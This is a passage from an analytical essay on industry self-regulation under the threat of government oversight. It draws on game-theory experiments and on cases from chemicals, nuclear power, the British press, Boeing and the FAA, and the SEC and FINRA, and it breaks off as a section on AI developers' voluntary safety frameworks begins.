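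Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game, and their numbers show how it works. An investment returns 200 with a probability of 25% and otherwise 20. A broker who lies about a good result gains 180, but ends up with nothing if caught. Brokers dislike risk, and the value they put on money rises with its square root. If the body investigates a share $p$ of all bad reports, the smallest fee $f$ that keeps a broker honest satisfies

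$$\sqrt{f} = (1-p)\sqrt{180}, \quad \text{so} \quad f = 180(1-p)^2.$$

Clients pay for the investigations. If each one costs $c$, a client can expect

$$65 - 45(1-p)^2 - 0.75\,c\,p.$$

The 65 is the average return on the investment, the next term is the average fee, and the last is the cost of investigating bad reports. Bad reports make up three quarters of all reports, and each investigation costs the industry body 10. Clients have other uses for their money, worth from 5 to 105, and hire a broker only if they expect to earn more by doing so.

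| Bad reports investigated | Fee for a good result | Client's expected return | Clients who invest | Brokers' payoff | Clients' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Left alone, the body chooses 32%, which is best for the brokers. With no investigations, the fee would be so high that most clients would stay away.

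Now there is also a government, which cares only about the clients and pays $c = 40$ for each investigation. If it did all the investigating, it would investigate a share of $1 - c/120$, or 67%. If the body investigates less than that, the government makes up the difference. Clients bear the cost of the government's expensive investigations, and some clients leave, which hurts the brokers too. The body therefore does better to investigate 67% itself. The government then has no need to investigate, and the brokers earn 11, which is less than the 17 they would earn without government oversight but more than they would earn if the government stepped in.

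In this outcome the government investigates nobody, but its power has led the industry body to investigate twice as large a share of bad reports. As with refusals of industry rules, counting government cases would miss this effect.

The self-regulatory body does just enough to keep the government out, so the result depends on how well the government could police the industry itself. If an investigation cost the government 55, it would aim for only 54%, and the body could stop there too. If it cost more than about 82, the government would choose less than the 32% that the brokers already prefer, and its power to step in would have no effect. An industry's own policing can therefore weaken when a government agency loses its investigators.

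Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, find similar behaviour in a model of financial reporting. Firms threatened with stricter disclosure rules mostly disclose just enough to prevent them. In many cases, firms can prevent the rules only if some disclose more than others, which gives firms an incentive to free-ride.

### A test with students' money

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the prediction in 2011 with 168 participants at a laboratory in Prague. Half played the industry body and half the government, under neutral labels. They played ten rounds with changing partners and earned real money. In the main version, each player could investigate 0%, 32% or 67% of reports. The industry player chose first, and the government player saw that choice before responding. Each cell below gives the industry player's payoff, then the government player's.

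| Industry body investigates | Government: none | Government: 32% | Government: 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

If the body does nothing, the government's best response is 67%, which leaves the body with a payoff of 8. If the body chooses 32%, the government adds another 32% and the body gets 10. Only a choice of 67% leads the government to add nothing and gives the body 11.

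In the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs reached the outcome the theory predicted, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Players in the government's role gave the best response more than 90% of the time in the last two rounds. Those in the body's role found their task harder because they had to work out how the other player would react.

Van Koten and Ortmann conclude that the experiment supports the model, which is a generous reading given that 40–50% of pairs still missed the prediction after practice. Some of the successes are also weak evidence of pre-emption. In one version of the game, the options were so coarse that the prediction changed to both players investigating a little. In another, rounding created a second predicted outcome in which the government also investigated. Only 72 participants played versions whose sole prediction was that the body would do all the investigating.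 Participants could also see the government's payoffs, whereas a real industry body has to guess how much its government would do.

### Promises that the government cannot check

The predicted good outcome depends on the government seeing how much the industry body investigates before making its own choice. But a body can announce a strict policy and then do less, and officials may find out only after the year ends. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) shows that the good outcome then does not occur.

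The table shows why. If the government trusts a promise of 67% and investigates nothing itself, the body can earn 17 by investigating only 32% of cases. A government that expects this will investigate 32% itself, because that raises its payoff from 7 to 9. The body's best response is then to investigate nothing. If the government expects that, it raises its own rate to 67%, and the body still has no reason to investigate. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The government does all the work at four times the body's cost per case, and the payoffs are 8 and 6 instead of 11 and 13.

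The proof covers any level of investigation, not just the three in the table. The government always tops up the total to the level it wants. Once the government is investigating, the self-regulatory body wants a lower total and cuts its own share. The only stable outcome is that the body does no investigating. Van Koten shows that the same happens if the government commits to its policy first.

In a second set of experiments, 216 participants played games in which both sides chose at the same time. By the last few rounds, 75–85% of pairs had reached the bad outcome. In the last five rounds, hardly any reached the outcome with the highest combined earnings. Participants settled on the bad outcome more reliably than those in the earlier experiment had settled on the good one.

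Van Koten proposes that the government supervise the self-regulatory body as well as its members, checking whether the body did what it had announced and penalising it if not. Checking the body should cost much less than investigating every broker. The published version, *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (2021), concludes that a government may need to oversee both. The SEC does this in the American securities industry, where it inspects brokers and also supervises FINRA, whose rules it approves. Critics think this supervision has become so intrusive that FINRA has grown bureaucratic, which would reduce the savings from delegating.

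The proof covers a single encounter. In practice, a government that discovers a broken promise can take over more of the work the following year, and a body that expects this has some reason to keep its word. Van Koten mentions reputation as a possible solution but does not model it.

### Why companies report their own violations

A firm can also police itself and report to the government directly. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that find a violation, report it promptly and fix it. Companies must also look for violations systematically and take steps to prevent new ones. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, report that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had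 failed to file reports or label hazardous materials, while others had shipped waste illegally or had not installed required pollution controls.

*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) examined how enforcement affects facilities' decisions to disclose their own violations. An earlier version of the study, *Turning Themselves In*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if inspectors had recently visited, the government had recently taken enforcement action against them, or the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. The study found some evidence that state laws granting immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that laws keeping a company's internal audits confidential did.

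Fear of inspectors may not fully explain why inspected plants disclose more violations. The EPA inspects plants where it expects problems, and those plants have more to disclose. Its targeted campaigns are somewhat better evidence, because the EPA often chose a whole industry and invited its companies to audit themselves before inspections increased, as it did in letters to small steel mills. But it did not choose the industries at random, so the same bias could affect this evidence.

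A company might also disclose a violation in the hope that inspectors will leave it alone. Stafford (2006), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more and that disclosure may reduce later enforcement. A plant could disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a serious one. Whether regulators should ease enforcement after a disclosure therefore depends on how the plant behaves afterward.

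Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied self-policing under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. On average, facilities that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. The evidence for both effects was strong only at facilities with clean records, not at those with a history of violations. In the final version, Toffel and Short (2011) report that firms that disclosed violations also complied better with the law. Compliance records are weaker evidence than the fall in toxic releases, because inspectors find fewer violations when they make fewer visits.

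Toffel and Short suggest that a company's confession to a violation is informative because it can harm the company. Confessing gives the regulator evidence against the company, which a badly run company has more reason to avoid. Most voluntary programmes require so little of their members that careless companies can join as easily as careful ones. The EPA advertised its WasteWise programme as free and flexible, and a company could join by filling in a short online form and then spend nothing.

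### What makes companies follow through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves, using a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

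Inspecting competitors may help because a plant that spends money on compliance then worries less that its rivals are saving money by cheating. The result about threats is more surprising, since the disclosure studies found that targeted scrutiny made companies more likely to disclose violations. Short and Toffel argue that companies regulate themselves partly out of a sense of obligation, which enforcement can strengthen or undermine.

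A simpler explanation is that threats bring in less committed companies. In a hypothetical group of 100 plants, 10 volunteer to police themselves and 8 of those do it properly. After receiving a threatening letter, another 30 sign up and 12 of them follow through. The plants that joined after the letter keep their promises half as often as the volunteers (40% against 80%), but the letter has raised the number of plants that police themselves properly from 8 to 20.

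If the threat only draws in reluctant companies, the EPA should keep sending letters and then inspect the companies that respond. If it weakens companies' sense of obligation, the letters could make some plants behave worse. Sending letters to a random selection of similar plants would help distinguish these two explanations, provided the EPA compared all the plants and not just those that signed up.

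This evidence mostly concerns a later stage than the finding that a threat of legislation gets industries to regulate themselves, so the two need not conflict. The plastics and paper industries that Héritier and Eckert studied faced the threat before they signed anything, while Short and Toffel start with facilities that have already made a commitment. A threat may persuade companies to sign without indicating which of them will keep their commitments. The threats also differ, because a bill in parliament concerns a whole industry and may never pass, whereas the EPA writes to a particular company to warn that inspectors may come under a law that already applies to it.

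Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement backed by penalties. The poor results among facilities with bad records are a serious limitation, because those are the facilities regulators would most like to see improve.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with hardly any inspection or punishment. Its reputation suffered after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so one firm's accident hurt them all. In 1989 the industry's main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Avoiding government intervention was one of the stated reasons, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation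 of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as pollution, accident prevention and relations with neighbours. They required companies to reduce waste but did not specify how much, so a firm could comply by saving paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the results with the chief executive's signature.

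No outsider had to check these reports. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one over Responsible Care when King and Lenox wrote. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, also limited the penalties the association could use.

King and Lenox set out two theories of what such a programme would do. One holds that companies would improve even without formal penalties, because their executives would embarrass laggards at meetings, share useful techniques and gradually adopt higher standards. The other predicts that dirty companies would join for the good name and carry on as before. Membership would then hide their poor performance, because outsiders could no longer use companies' own responses to tell the good from the bad.

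The results favour the second theory. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox's research covered about 1,500 firms. Members became cleaner more slowly than the industry as a whole, whose improvement Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox also found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join.

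That last finding makes the first harder to interpret. If dirtier companies join, they may improve slowly because they have old plants or difficult products, not because of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from these differences, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on something that affects the outcome only by changing whether a company joins. One instrument was the characteristics of a company's other plants. A chemical company may join Responsible Care because some of its plants attract a lot of criticism, and all its plants then become members, including some that had little to do with the decision.

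They estimate that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Across all the plants, pollution was falling by about 4% a year. The estimate depends on the company's other plants having no separate influence on the plant's pollution. That could fail if, for instance, a company under pressure in one town moves its dirtiest production to another. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) say researchers disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work, and count both studies among those that suggest harm.

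Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two thirds, again allowing for the fact that companies choose whether to join. The result for accidents may differ from that for routine pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, so even a selfish company benefits from good advice on preventing one. Much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, so advice alone gives a company little reason to spend money on reducing it.

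The trade association changed the programme after this criticism. Terry Yosie, speaking for it in the Duke Chronicle article, replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes how the association made independent certification mandatory for all participants in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

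Certification makes it harder for a company to adopt the codes only on paper, since an auditor visits and looks for the required procedures. But an auditor who certifies a management system checks whether the company sets and tracks goals, and a company with modest goals can pass. Certification also doesn't give the trade association a stronger penalty than expulsion. King argues that successful programmes need both impartial checks and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

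### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry has had both since soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. That December the companies running the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Like the chemical companies, they knew the public would blame all of them for the next accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

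INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know good practice and watch operators at work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn them at a yearly meeting, where those with poor results face colleagues whose own businesses are at risk.

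A chief executive who ignores a bad rating faces higher insurance costs as well as embarrassment. The plants' owners insure their property through a jointly owned company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good ratings. Because the owners would share the cost of an accident, they also have a financial interest in the accuracy of each other's ratings.

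The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, backs up the self-policing done by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It has its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down, which costs the owner a great deal in replacement electricity. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The commission's staff can also read INPO's reports and watch some of its evaluations, so they can judge whether INPO is doing its job. This is close to the light supervision that van Koten recommends.

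Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could and could not do alone. For years INPO told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the plant was badly run, but the company's executives failed to fix it. In March 1987, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, the NRC shut the plant down. INPO then criticized the executives directly, and in a January 1988 letter INPO's president called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Philadelphia Electric's president resigned soon afterwards and its chairman retired early. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

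Private pressure did not succeed until after the shutdown, which suggests that INPO needed the regulator. The NRC might have accepted new procedures at the plant without a change in senior management, and the industry's own experts were better placed to demand that change. But the shutdown was costing the company a great deal, and its executives might have had to leave even if INPO had said nothing.

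The industry's record since then is good. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong, and by the late 1990s most went a year without such a shutdown. INPO's share of the credit is uncertain, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. Every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so the results can't be skewed by which companies chose to join, but there are also no nonmembers to compare them with.

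INPO and the NRC can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin lining still held back the high-pressure water inside. Both organisations had inspected the plant while the damage was growing.

Few industries could copy this arrangement. INPO has few members, all running similar plants, and none can leave without giving up nuclear power. For its first two decades most were local monopolies, so they could share their methods without helping a competitor. An accident at one plant could close the others. The regulator already had staff at every site and could stop production at any of them. The chemical industry had about the same reason to fear for its reputation, but its members made thousands of different products, competed with one another, and had no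 outside inspector tied to their programme.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, speed up the licensing of new reactors and remove unnecessary burdens from its inspection programme. Some inspections may add little to safety at plants that have run well for decades, but executives heed INPO's warnings partly because ignoring them risks a visit from the NRC. Peach Bottom's executives ignored those warnings for years even when the NRC had inspectors at the plant.

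## How a government's powers become ceremonial

When a government has not used a power for years, the industry may be behaving well to avoid it, or may have stopped taking it seriously. The same question arises about the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a private regulator to which most British newspapers belong. IPSO upholds about 1% of the complaints it receives and has never fined a publisher. According to Press Gazette's *Lisa Nandy 'really concerned' by lack of complaints upheld by IPSO*, Nandy, Britain's culture secretary, asked in 2026 whether everything in the press was accurate or the system needed to be tougher. IPSO replied that it gets publishers to fix problems before a fine becomes necessary.

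The 1% figure is weak evidence either way. Many complaints are duplicates or concern publications outside IPSO's remit. In 2025 IPSO concluded 308 separate complaints, ruled on 115 of them and upheld 53. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, has legal powers that IPSO lacks, but upheld only 0.03% of complaints in the first eight months of 2025.

### Evidence that a power works

Years without fines are weak evidence that a government's power to fine has become ceremonial if a working power would rarely be needed. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks the power is equally likely to be working or ceremonial. A ceremonial power is certain to go unused for ten years. A working power might have only a 60% chance of going unused, because firms sometimes misjudge what they can get away with and are fined. Ten years without fines would then lower the probability that the power works from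 50% to $0.6/(0.6+1)$, or about 38%.

Other evidence can move the estimate further. Suppose the industry tightened its draft rules after officials objected, and that this had a 70% chance of happening under a working power and 10% under a ceremonial one. The odds that the power works were 0.6 to 1 after the quiet decade. They now rise to

$$0.6 \times \frac{0.7}{0.1} = 4.2$$

to 1, a probability of about 81%.

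FINRA's rule on customer complaints and Australia's search engine code both changed in this way. But an industry could deliberately file a weak draft to leave room for concessions, so changes that cost firms money are more convincing than changes in wording.

Officials also have to be able to tell a good rule from a bad one. Outsiders can partly judge this by comparing the number and experience of the staff with the work they review. But good staff don't prove that a power works. Past use of the power is also evidence, though it becomes less reliable as officials leave and governments change.

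The best evidence of a power's effect is a change in the industry's conduct after the power becomes stronger or weaker, because researchers can compare the same firms before and after. But governments tend to strengthen their powers right after a scandal, when firms are already being careful for other reasons. A power that weakens with little publicity, through a budget cut or an obscure court ruling, provides a cleaner test.

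### How powers decay

After a scandal, confronting an industry is politically rewarding. The government takes a new power or threatens a law, the industry promises to change, and the public moves on. A minister who used the power after that would have to fight the industry for little credit from voters. Firms can see this, so they start to cut back on compliance, and each lapse that goes unpunished makes the next one look safer. Pressure on the PVC makers faded after they signed their recycling agreement, although they still met their target.

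Disagreement between public authorities has a similar effect, but only when a sanction needs the consent of several. If three authorities must all agree, and each independently has a 70% chance of agreeing, the chance of a sanction is only 34%, and the industry can block it by persuading just one of them. If any of the three can act alone, the chance is 97%.

Delegation itself can cause an agency to lose expertise. When an agency hands technical work to an industry, its own engineers do less of it and get out of practice. Some leave for the companies that now do the work, and their replacements have never done it. The agency then finds it harder to judge which tasks are too risky to hand over, so it relies on the industry's advice and delegates more.

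Some powers would do too much harm if used. Suppose that shutting down a firm would do the public harm worth 100, while the firm's violation does harm worth 30. A sensible agency won't order the shutdown, and the firm knows it. A fine that costs 5 to impose would be a more credible threat, though much less severe.

Courts can narrow a power when an industry sues, as Germany's Federal Social Court did when it limited the health ministry to checking whether directives were legal. Officials may then avoid even the uses the court still allows, for fear of losing again. Litigation can also expand a power, as it did when the horseracing rulings led Congress to give the FTC more authority.

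Finally, a power may never take effect. British statutes often let a minister decide when a section comes into force. Parliament can then take credit for acting, while the minister has no deadline for bringing the section into force. The industry can lobby each new minister, and the minister loses little by waiting. As the delay grows, firms make arrangements that assume the section will stay out of force, so bringing it into force becomes more disruptive.

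### British newspapers and section 40

In July 2011 the British public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. The government asked a judge, Brian Leveson, to investigate the press. In November 2012 he recommended that newspapers set up a new self-regulatory organization, independent of editors and owners, and that a separate body check whether it met certain standards. The government created the Press Recognition Panel to do the checking.

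Newspapers did not have to join an approved regulator, so Parliament added incentives, mainly through section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. A newspaper that stayed out could have had to pay its opponent's legal costs even after winning in court, if the judge considered that reasonable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Media Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2023). Newspapers that joined would have been protected.

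Suppose each side in a libel case spends £200,000 and the loser normally pays both sides' costs. A newspaper that wins four cases out of five then pays an average of £80,000 per case. Section 40 would have raised this to £400,000 for a newspaper outside the approved system, if judges made no exceptions. A member of the system that paid only its own costs when it lost would have paid an average of £40,000.

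Costs on this scale gave newspapers a strong reason to join, but also a serious objection, because a rich person with a weak claim could have used the threat of costs to scare a local paper away from a true story. The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing from the publishers' trade body, argued that governments had good reason to leave section 40 dormant.

Section 40 could have no effect until publishers had an approved regulator to join. In October 2016 the Panel approved Impress, whose members were mostly small publishers. Ministers could then have brought the section into force, but they held a public consultation instead. Many newspapers campaigned against the section in early 2017, and the Conservatives promised in that year's election manifesto to repeal it, according to MediaWrites. Parliament repealed it in the *Media Act 2024* (2024).

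In a 1995 case brought by the Fire Brigades Union, Britain's highest court held that a minister need not bring a law into force by any particular date, but must keep considering whether to do so. Whitmey (2018) would give ministers less freedom, objecting that they should not have treated whether to bring section 40 into force as a policy choice, because Parliament had enacted it as part of an integrated scheme.

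Outsiders also struggled to check the claim that section 40 would ruin publishers. The culture department had analysed the finances in September 2016 but refused a request for the information. Inforrm (2024), a blog on media law, reports that the Information Commissioner ordered disclosure and that the department answered in November 2024, six months after the repeal.

Most large publishers founded IPSO in 2014, and it never sought the Panel's approval. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Independent* and the *Evening Standard* chose to regulate themselves, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*. No major national newspaper joined Impress. The small publishers that joined never got the protection from legal costs that Parliament had promised.

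IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million. LabourList's campaign article *Press regulation is the simplest test of whether Starmer will govern* (2026) says IPSO has never fined or investigated any title. The claim about investigations presumably refers to formal investigations into a publisher's general standards, since IPSO investigated 555 individual complaints in 2025.

The possibility of a costs penalty may still have led to one concession. In spring 2018, while peers were trying to add a similar penalty to a data protection bill, IPSO announced compulsory low-cost arbitration for claims against participating national newspapers. Leveson had wanted cheap arbitration so that ordinary people could afford to bring claims. IPSO had already run a voluntary scheme, but the timing suggests publishers wanted to show Parliament that a law was unnecessary.

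If section 40 was still restraining newspapers, its repeal should have made their conduct worse. Complaints to IPSO fell from 8,045 in 2023 to 6,655 in 2024 and 6,534 in 2025, but this is only weak evidence that the section had stopped restraining them. Complaints are a poor measure of conduct, since a single column can account for most of a year's total, as happened in 2022, when there were 38,658. Publishers had also known since 2017 that the government wanted to repeal the section, so any effect on their behaviour probably came before the repeal itself.

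Surveys suggest that the public sees no improvement. *The public haven't been fooled* (Cearns, 2025) reports that six in ten people think false or misleading reporting is becoming more common, and that only 3% want an industry-run regulator. Cearns chairs the Press Recognition Panel, which commissioned the survey and would have more work if newspapers joined the approved system. The survey also measures people's impressions of the press, which may differ from how it behaves.

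### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Section 40 was never in force, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had extensive powers over Boeing and used them regularly. It must certify each new airliner design, but lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It can keep any task for itself and take back work it has delegated.

*Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports an official audit's finding that about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work. The FAA office that oversaw them had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers.

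Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing showed the FAA 482 slides at a technical meeting in May 2012, and two lines of text mentioned the MCAS software. Boeing presented it as a minor change that would operate only at higher speeds (Insurance Journal, 2020).

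In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the control surface on the tail more than four times as far. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within four seconds, so it gave the system a less critical safety rating, which let it avoid a more complex assessment. It did not point out the changes to the FAA's certification engineers. Soon afterwards an FAA official agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals without knowing that the software had become more powerful.

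The FAA's flight-test staff had learned that MCAS now worked over a wider range of speeds, but the information did not reach all the offices that needed it. The FAA had planned to review the software itself but handed final approval to Boeing late in the process. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

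Boeing's secrecy would have been a problem for any overseer. The *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS malfunction and judged the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure.

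The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, put more weight on the FAA's own capacity. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel concluded that too few FAA specialists may have worked on the plane and that some of the agency's engineers had limited experience in key technical areas. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The agency relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not flagged MCAS as one.

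The House staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing, while the international team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the agency stayed closely involved. Both describe an FAA that lacked expertise in 2016. To show that delegation caused the shortage, one would also need to know how capable the agency was before it delegated so much.

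More engineers might not have been enough, because an agency can employ experts and still disregard their advice. The House staff also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

### How the FAA used its powers after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so, which shows the advantage of having several authorities that can each act alone. Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020. The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual plane is safe to fly. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022.

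In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA then limited Boeing's production to 38 MAX jets a month. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after reviewing Boeing's production lines. By late May 2026 Boeing had passed the review it needed to increase production to 47 a month, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

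The FAA returned the power to issue certificates to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Inspectors found similar production quality whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificate, and the FAA announced that Boeing would issue certificates for all MAX and 787 planes from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Alternating weeks is a better design than a before-and-after comparison, because any general improvement at the factory affects both sets of planes. But the certificate comes at the end of production, so planes from the same assembly line should be about equally well built whoever signs for them. Boeing also knew that the FAA was watching the results. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the FAA could safely give up this task, but not much evidence of how Boeing would behave with less supervision,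 or how well its employees would check a new design.

### A regular audit of the SEC

Congress can notice neglect before a disaster because the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. The first review, in 2012, found "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight*. The SEC also did not look at how FINRA reviewed its existing rules, so the SEC could not tell whether FINRA was checking that those rules worked.

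By the 2021 audit, the SEC was overseeing FINRA much more closely. GAO found that the SEC had conducted 69 reviews between 2018 and 2020. These often identified deficiencies, and FINRA typically proposed corrections. But GAO thought the SEC made too little use of the findings to assess its own oversight. Financial Planning's *SEC changes FINRA exams based on watchdog recommendations* reports that the SEC then adopted new performance measures and procedures for following up on significant findings.

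GAO's *Securities Regulation* counted 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes begun in fiscal years 2021–2023, covering eight of the ten areas that the law lists. The earlier count of 69 may have included other kinds of review, so the number of inspections has not necessarily fallen.

These audits show that an agency can neglect part of its job and later improve without a catastrophe. They are less useful for judging expertise, because GAO checked what the SEC inspected and how it followed up, not whether SEC inspectors could spot a weak FINRA investigation. An agency can meet every procedural recommendation and still lack people with that skill.

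### Reviving a dormant power after a scandal

Decay arguably matters less than it seems, because a government can start using a neglected power again as soon as something goes wrong, without passing a new law. Firms that expect it to do so have a reason to behave even when nothing has gone wrong. The FAA grounded a whole fleet and later capped Boeing's production under powers it already had. The cap hurt Boeing financially, and the company replaced much of its senior leadership after the 2024 accident.

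But the FAA revived its oversight too late to prevent the second crash. It began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. Its managers were still reviewing the resulting report when the second plane went down, killing 157 people.

A scandal also gives an agency the will to act before it gives the knowledge to do so. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Boeing had also concealed for over a year that a warning did not work on more than 80% of MAX planes, and two House committee leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, complained that the FAA had failed to act over it. The FAA itself had issued the certificates for new MAX jets since 2019, so it had certified the Alaska Airlines plane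 with the missing bolts.

In Britain, revival failed completely. In December 2023 the High Court found that Mirror Group newspapers had hacked phones extensively. Parliament repealed section 40 five months later. Press Gazette reported that some peers protested, blaming a "wicked" deal with newspaper owners. The ruling concerned old hacking, so it may have shocked people less than the revelations of 2011, but even those had not brought section 40 into force. LabourList counts seven inquiries in 80 years that proposed independent regulation, and says governments gave in to press lobbying each time.

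Newspapers can damage a politician's reputation in a way that an aircraft manufacturer can't, which may explain much of the difference. The form of the powers also mattered. FAA officials could ground the MAX themselves, whereas section 40 needed a minister to bring it into force and a judge to apply it. After Parliament repealed it, reviving it required a new law. Labour promised press reforms in opposition but had not enacted them more than 18 months after taking office. Nandy said the government would tread carefully.

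The FAA approved the largest version of the MAX in October 2026 after extensive safety reviews, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing is issuing certificates again and its production is rising. The FAA may be responding sensibly to better manufacturing, or its scrutiny may be fading again. The Department of Transportation's inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule on how the FAA assesses new technology in older designs, such as MCAS.

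## AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks and their record

When Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, no government could reject it, replace it or penalise the company for ignoring it. Laws in California and the EU have since given such documents some legal weight, but developers still choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results.

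### How a framework works

A framework starts from a list of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons.

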